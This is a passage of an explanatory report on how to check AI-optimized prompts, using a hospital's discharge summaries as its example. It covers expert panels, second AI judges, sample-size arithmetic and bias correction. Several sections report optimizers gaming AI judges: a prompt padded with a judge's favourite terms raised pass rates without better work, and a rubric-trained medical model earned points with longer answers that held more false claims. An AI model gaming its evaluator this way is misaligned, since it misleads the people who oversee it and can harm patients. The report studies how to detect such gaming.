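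The doctors should vote on the summaries before reading the prompts, because a doctor who has read the new prompt may recognize its style in the summaries, which would defeat the blinding. Alternatively, the hospital can ask a different doctor to read the prompts. It can also shorten the new prompt before anyone reads it by removing whatever doesn't affect the score. Biddulph and Carroll generally cut prompts to less than half their length with little loss of reward, and the shortened versions still described the trick.

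### When the optimizer learns the judge's favorite words

The loopholes in those three tasks were deliberate, but Wahi describes one that an optimizer found by itself. An AI system checked contract clauses and explained its findings, and an AI judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at finding actual problems in the contracts.

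This account comes from one engineer, who doesn't say how many explanations the percentages are based on. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But the change is too large to be a minor fluctuation, and it took only an ordinary optimizer and a judge with a preference to produce it.

A panel would have been more likely to notice the preamble if each lawyer had read twenty explanations in a row, because the wording was the same every time. In a single explanation, it might have seemed professional. The best protection was the separate measure of whether the system had found the right problems, which no preamble could affect.

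Tuning the AI judge to agree with experts can overfit the judge's prompt too. When Wahi tuned the judge of code quality on 15 software directories, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80 percent of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge must have matched about 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent.

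Overfitting probably explains much of that drop, but perhaps not all of it. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so that model's mistakes may have caused some of the drop. The hospital can avoid this ambiguity by having its doctors score two batches of letters, one to tune the AI judge and one to test it.

### What human raters have confirmed

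Wu and colleagues asked 10 graduate students to check their optimizer's results. For each of 20 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of questions and reference answers, the students saw two unlabeled answers in random order. One answer came from a prompt found by the team's optimizer and the other from a rival optimizer's prompt. On average, 87 percent of the students preferred the answer that the AI judge had scored higher.

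This sounds like strong support for the judge, but it is weak evidence that optimization had helped:

- Both answers came from optimized prompts, so the students never compared an optimized prompt with the original.
- The 87 percent measures agreement with the judge, whichever optimizer the judge preferred. It doesn't show how often the students preferred the new method.
- Wu and colleagues included only questions where the judge had given the two answers different scores. The check therefore says nothing about cases where the judge saw no difference and a person might have.
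- The students were volunteers, with no stated expertise in the subjects of the questions. They were asked to consider accuracy, but the judge had a reference answer to compare with, and the students apparently saw only the question material and the two answers.
- Ten people read the same 20 pairs. Their 200 votes reveal a good deal about those pairs but much less about other questions.

Even perfect agreement would leave the fourth premise open, because the students and the judge may share a liking for fluent answers.

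The experienced professionals who rated AI work for GDPval were much better qualified. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, and they report that its win rate with the experts rose by 5 percentage points. Most of the prompt was about formatting. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of the model's PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent.

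This shows that better instructions can produce work that experts prefer, and the improvement was clearly real, since black squares in a report are a defect. But people wrote the prompt after looking at the model's mistakes, without automatic search. They also gave the model better tools for fetching files from the web and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts, so the prompt may not account for all 5 points. Formatting is also easy for any reader to see, so a prompt that fixed it but left the calculations wrong would have won votes too.

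Human judges in *PREFPO* preferred its prompts to TextGrad's, but they rated the prompts themselves, and a tidy prompt can still produce poor answers.

None of these three checks had qualified people compare the outputs of an automatically optimized prompt with those of the prompt it replaced. The hospital's test, with three doctors and twenty letters, would be small, but it would make that comparison. Adding known-answer summaries from both prompts would also show whether the doctors had started to miss more errors, which the other checks didn't measure.

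### A second AI judge

A cheaper check is to score the finished summaries with an AI judge that was not used in the optimization. Wu and colleagues did this for one category of questions. Llama 3.3, the judge they had used during the search, scored answers from their prompts 0.18 points higher than the rival's on a five-point scale. Four judges from other companies also scored those answers higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Llama's scoring alone therefore does not explain the lead, though the lead was only half as large with the newest judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

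A different judge is especially useful when the original one is weak. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical questions. Each question had its own rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge decided which points the answer had earned. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose until the end, but the model's results on OpenAI's HealthBench conversations peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of their gain. Three stronger models that had no role in the training unanimously rejected 39 percent of the judge's newly awarded points early in training and 65 percent by the end.

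With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, but a further comparison suggested that much of the problem remained. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three outside models compare the trained model's answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. The outside models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

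When the same judges used seven-point scales without the rubric, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9 percent to errors or faults it should avoid. A model could therefore earn points by adding material, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims.

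A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If the AI judge's rubric gives credit for listing medications, allergies, tests, appointments and warnings, the optimizer may produce a summary nearly as long as the letter. Another company's model using the same rubric would probably also score that summary highly. The outside judge needs different instructions as well as different weights. Perhaps it should be given only the letter and the two summaries, and asked which summary a busy general practitioner would rather receive.

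This evidence has two important gaps. First, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model's weights, so a prompt optimizer using the same rubrics might do less damage. Second, only AI models judged overall preference. The three outside models had agreed reasonably well with human experts on individual rubric points, but nobody asked doctors which complete answers they preferred. Doctors would probably also object to long answers with more errors, but the study doesn't establish this.

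An outside judge stays useful only while the optimizer has no access to its verdicts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a similar safeguard when they had an AI agent write difficult tests for other models. Because the agent could have made the tests hard only for the models it was practicing on, the researchers tried the tests on a cheap outside model after every round and on an expensive one at the end, and never showed the agent either result. The hospital's engineer could use outside judges in the same way, but choosing among dozens of prompts by the outside score would turn that score into another proxy.

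The outside judge can also help select which summaries the doctors read. Summaries on which the two AI judges disagree are good candidates, since at least one judge must be wrong or using a different standard. But the doctors should also read some chosen at random, because both judges may have missed a wrong dose in a confidently worded summary.

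## The cost of a panel and the gains it can detect

The fifth premise is that the hospital can afford to have doctors read enough letters to tell a real gain from luck. Most letters drawn at random will contain nothing a doctor objects to, but the hospital still pays to have them read. It can usually afford enough reading if the new summaries are much better than the old ones. If the gain is as small as the 5 points that a better prompt brought GPT-5 on GDPval, the test may cost more than the gain is worth.

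### What a verdict costs

Each comparison on GDPval took an expert over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so testing a single model took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The reviewers who judged finished research projects for Si and colleagues spent 52.5 minutes and earned $50 per review.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were much quicker, giving 3,069 judgments in about 242 hours. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, though nobody paid that sum because some of the lawyers worked for free. They value law-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125, which implies that about 21 hours of law-firm time account for over 40 percent of the estimated value. At the cheap end, Wen and colleagues paid their readers $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute verdict.

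Advertised pay varies just as widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks recruiting platforms' job boards. On December 4, 2026, the median offer for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, and for law from $20 to $141. Part of the spread probably comes from hiring in countries with different wages.

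*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports offers of $100 an hour or more for specialized professionals, so $100 an hour is a reasonable figure for a rough budget. This rate excludes the platform's fee and the time someone spends writing instructions and checking the work.

### How many letters the doctors must read

Suppose one doctor votes on each of n letters, and each vote independently has the same chance p of going to the new summary. The share of votes for the new summary will vary by chance around p, with a standard deviation of

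√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the two prompts are equally good, p is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5/√n. Researchers usually call a result *significant* if equally good prompts would produce a share that far from one half less than 5 percent of the time. The share must then be at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half, which is 0.98/√n. They also usually want a *power* of 80 percent, meaning that the test will find a preference of the expected size four times in five. For that, p must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

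n = ((0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

A 60:40 preference therefore takes 194 comparisons, and a 55:45 preference takes about 780. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the work.

These numbers are right only if the doctors always pick the better summary. If they agree with each other only 71 percent of the time, a true 60:40 lead yields 56.48 percent of the votes under the simple model of disagreement above. Using 0.5648 in the formula raises the number of comparisons needed from 194 to about 465. In the last column of the table, each comparison counts as one hour and $100.

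| New summary really better on | Letters needed if doctors never err | Letters needed at 71% agreement | Cost at 71% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of letters | 780 | 1,870 | $187,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 465 | $46,500 |
| 70% | 47 | 115 | $11,500 |
| 80% | 20 | 50 | $5,000 |

The hospital would pay less than this, because a doctor can read a discharge letter and two summaries in perhaps 12 minutes. At that speed, 465 letters take 93 hours, which would cost between about $3,400 and $16,700 at the lowest and highest median rates for medicine. A large hospital can afford that, but 93 hours is far more than the afternoon of reading it had planned.

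Twenty letters can reliably detect only a very strong preference. With one vote per letter, the new prompt must win at least 15 of the 20 for the result to be significant. If each vote has a 60 percent chance of favoring the new prompt, it will win 15 or more only about one time in eight. When it does, it will have won at least 75 percent of the votes, so small tests that find a significant preference also exaggerate it. If the new prompt wins 12, the hospital can't conclude that the two prompts are equally good.

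Small panels are even worse at finding rare, serious errors. If the doctors read 20 new summaries and find no wrong doses, the true rate could still be almost 14 percent. At that rate, a sample of 20 would have no wrong doses about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰). After 194 summaries with no wrong doses, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent. A pharmacist or a program that checks every dose against the record can cover many more summaries than the doctors.

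The number of comparisons needed also depends on the design of the test. GDPval compares each model with a human professional, so measuring the effect of a new prompt this way means comparing two win rates. If both are near 50 percent and all the comparisons are independent, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,570 comparisons for each version, or over 3,100 in total, four times as many as comparing the old and new outputs directly. The hospital should therefore compare its old and new summaries side by side, as it planned to, unless it also wants to know how either compares with a doctor's own.

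### More doctors or more letters

Three doctors reading the same 20 letters give 60 votes, but those votes carry less information than one vote on each of 60 letters. If a new summary happens to be unusually good, all three doctors will tend to prefer it, and their agreement shows more about that letter than about the prompt.

Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation r between two votes on the same letter. If m doctors each read n letters, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is about

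nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

When the two prompts win about equally often, 71 percent agreement corresponds to an r of 0.42. The hospital's 60 votes then give about as much information as 33 independent votes. However many doctors judged the same 20 letters, their votes could never give more information than about 48 independent votes.

Detecting a 60:40 lead involves the same trade-off. With one vote per letter, the hospital needs 465 letters and 465 readings. With a majority vote of three, it needs about 280 letters but 840 readings. Even a panel so large that it never erred would need 194 letters. Since a hospital has plenty of discharge letters and few spare doctors, it should give most letters to one doctor each and share just enough of them to measure agreement. A law firm with only 30 suitable tasks may well want several votes on each.

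Treating every review as independent can make an uncertain result look significant. Si and colleagues had 181 reviews of 43 research projects. When they counted each review separately, human ideas beat AI ideas significantly on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, with p-values of 0.01. When they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the averages, the p-values rose to between 0.17 and 0.27. Unlike the first test, the second allowed for a difference in either direction, but that only doubles a p-value, so most of the increase came from counting projects instead of reviews.

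The doctors are also a sample, so the hospital would do better to split the 465 letters among fifteen doctors than among three, even though the total hours are the same.

### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few expensive ones

An AI judge can compare thousands of summaries for very little money, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced as a general method, uses a small number of expert verdicts to measure that bias and subtract it. For a simple average, the estimate is

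AI share on the large sample + (expert share − AI share on the small sample)

Suppose the AI judge picks the new summary for 66 percent of 2,000 letters. The hospital draws another 200 letters at random and gets both a doctor's verdict and the AI judge's verdict on each. The doctors pick the new summary for 110 of these letters (55 percent) and the AI judge picks it for 130 (65 percent). The AI judge therefore picks the new summary about 10 points more often than doctors do, and the corrected estimate is 66 + (55 − 65), or 56 percent.

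The margin of error has two parts, one for the bias measured on the small sample and one for the AI share on the large sample:

1.96 √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the AI verdicts / 2,000)

If the doctors and the AI judge agree on 170 of the 200 letters, the AI judge is more favorable on 25 and less favorable on 5. The variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.10², or 0.14, and the variance of the AI verdicts is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. The corrected estimate is therefore 56 percent, give or take 5.6 points. The doctors' votes alone would give 55 percent, give or take 6.9 points. Without the AI judge, the doctors would have had to read about 305 letters instead of 200 to reach a margin of 5.6 points.

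The method works because the doctor and the AI judge look at the same letters. If they usually agree, the difference between them varies less than the doctors' votes do, and 200 letters are enough to measure it fairly well. If they often disagree, the full correction can give a noisier estimate than the doctors' votes alone. A refined version gives the AI verdicts a weight between zero and one, depending on how closely they track the experts'. In this example the best weight is about two-thirds, which reduces the margin to 5.1 points.

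Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the quality of the AI judge, but they assume that both samples come from the same source and that the verdicts used to check the judge weren't used to build it. If the engineer tuned the AI judge's prompt on the doctors' marks, the hospital needs new marks for the correction. It must also exclude any letters it gave the doctors because two AI judges disagreed about them, since those are harder than average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume that earlier verdicts don't affect which items are selected, though newer versions relax this assumption.

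Many developers skip the correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat an AI judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

The correction brings the AI judge's verdicts into line with the doctors' verdicts, even when the doctors are wrong. If the new summaries have made the doctors miss more errors, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake, with a smaller margin of error. This limit matters more for optimized text than for most other uses.

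### A limit on the savings

The example saved about a third of the reading, and with the best weight it would have saved about 45 percent. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much further such methods can go. Let ρ be the correlation between the expert's verdict and the AI judge's verdict on the same item. However many AI verdicts the hospital buys, they can't make its expert verdicts worth more than

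1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model it judges. The AI verdicts can therefore at most double the value of the expert verdicts, which saves at most half of them. The proof needs these conditions:

- The expert and the AI judge both give yes-or-no verdicts, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
- The items for the experts are a random sample, chosen without regard to their content.
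- The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, and uses only the verdicts, not the texts themselves.
- The AI judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are right.

Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to express the idea that the judge is no better than the model. Suppose that 90 of every 100 summaries are sound and the AI judge agrees with the pharmacist on 90 of them. A judge that approved everything would agree just as often, and its verdicts would be worthless. If the judge catches 5 of the 10 faulty summaries and wrongly rejects 5 sound ones, ρ² is about 0.20, and adding the judge is equivalent to having at most 1.25 times as many verdicts from the pharmacist. Even in the best case, where the judge catches all 10 faulty summaries and wrongly rejects 10 sound ones, the factor is only 1.8. As the model improves, there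 are fewer faults to find, and the judge's own mistakes more easily outnumber them.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings with real judges, on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor still stayed below two when the judged model was as strong as the judge. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used, and it also covers any other cheap rater, including a crowd that stands in for experts.

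A comparison of two prompts often does not meet the last condition. In the example with 2,000 letters, the new summary wins about 56 percent of the time and the AI judge agrees with the doctors on 85 percent of letters, so the judge's agreement rate exceeds the score it is used to estimate. The more general limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) still applies. When the two prompts win about equally often, ρ is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, so the AI judge would have to agree with a doctor on more than 85 percent of letters to double the value of the doctors' votes.

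On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time. That gives a ρ of about 0.32 and a factor of 1.11, which would reduce the 465 comparisons to about 420. Even a judge that always picked the better product would have a limited effect, because an expert's single vote is partly noise that no judge can predict. If experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time, such a judge would have a factor of about 1.7, and the experts would still have to make 270 comparisons.

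Larger savings are possible where checking a text is much easier than writing it. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the factor to four. Checking whether a dose in the summary matches the dose in the letter is probably much easier than writing the summary, but deciding which of two good summaries a general practitioner would prefer probably isn't.

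### How a panel wears out

So far the hospital has tested one new prompt once. In practice the engineer may have 20 candidates and want the doctors to choose among them.

Suppose all 20 candidate prompts are exactly as good as the old prompt. The doctors compare each one with the old prompt on 20 letters, with one vote per letter. Each candidate should win about 10 votes, but the luckiest of the 20 will win 14.1 on average, or about 71 percent. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one candidate wins 15 or more, which would count as significant if the hospital had tested only that candidate. The engineer would then report that doctors prefer the new prompt, and no one could spot the mistake from the winner's votes alone.

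This is the winner's curse that affects best-of-n sampling, with doctors in place of the AI judge. The calculation treats the candidates' results as independent. If they are all tested on the same letters, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, and the winner's lead will be somewhat smaller. Longer tests also shrink the inflation, but they are expensive. With 194 letters per candidate, the doctors would have to make 3,880 comparisons, and the luckiest prompt would still win about 57 percent of its votes.

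A cheaper remedy is to test the chosen prompt on letters that weren't used to choose it. The engineer picks one prompt by any method, including the AI judge or a small panel, and stops changing it. The doctors then compare it with the old prompt on new letters. If the prompt is no better than the old one and won 71 percent by luck, it will win about half of the new letters, and its chance of winning 15 or more of 20 is about 2 percent.

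The panel needs summaries of letters that were not used to develop the prompt. A prompt that the engineer adjusted after seeing how it handled one complicated patient will probably do unusually well on that patient again, even if the summary is new. Yang and colleagues released many versions of the work for each legal task, and they advise using separate tasks for development and evaluation.

The hospital can use each batch of letters for only one final test. If the chosen prompt fails and the engineer tries the runner-up on the same letters, those letters are now helping to choose the prompt and no longer provide an independent check. Even with a new batch each time, repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If ten prompts are no better than the old one and each is tested on its own 20 letters, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one will win at least 15 of the 20 votes.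 Checking the votes as they come in and stopping at the first significant result also raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5 percent to about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how many letters the doctors will read and how many attempts the engineer will get.

Fresh letters protect against lucky results, but not against text that has adapted to the doctors themselves. Suppose the doctors complain after the first round that the summaries sound hesitant, and the engineer tells the model to be more definite. In the next round, they approve more summaries. The summaries may be better, or the doctors may now be missing errors that the hesitant wording used to help them notice. They would miss the same kinds of errors with new letters, because the problem comes from how they read. A few rounds of comments are a much weaker search than hundreds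 of automatic ones, so the damage is probably small at first, but it grows if the same three doctors guide every revision.

The final test should therefore use doctors who had no part in the earlier rounds, along with the pharmacist's check of the facts. However, the new doctors may have different standards. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on decisions that European executives face, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. It adds that testing newer models gets harder as the researchers lose access to the original experts.

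A score of 4.1 from this year's panel isn't comparable with a score of 3.8 from last year's. The hospital can instead have each new panel compare the old and new summaries directly. To make this possible, it should keep copies of the old summaries, the old prompt and a record of the model that ran it.
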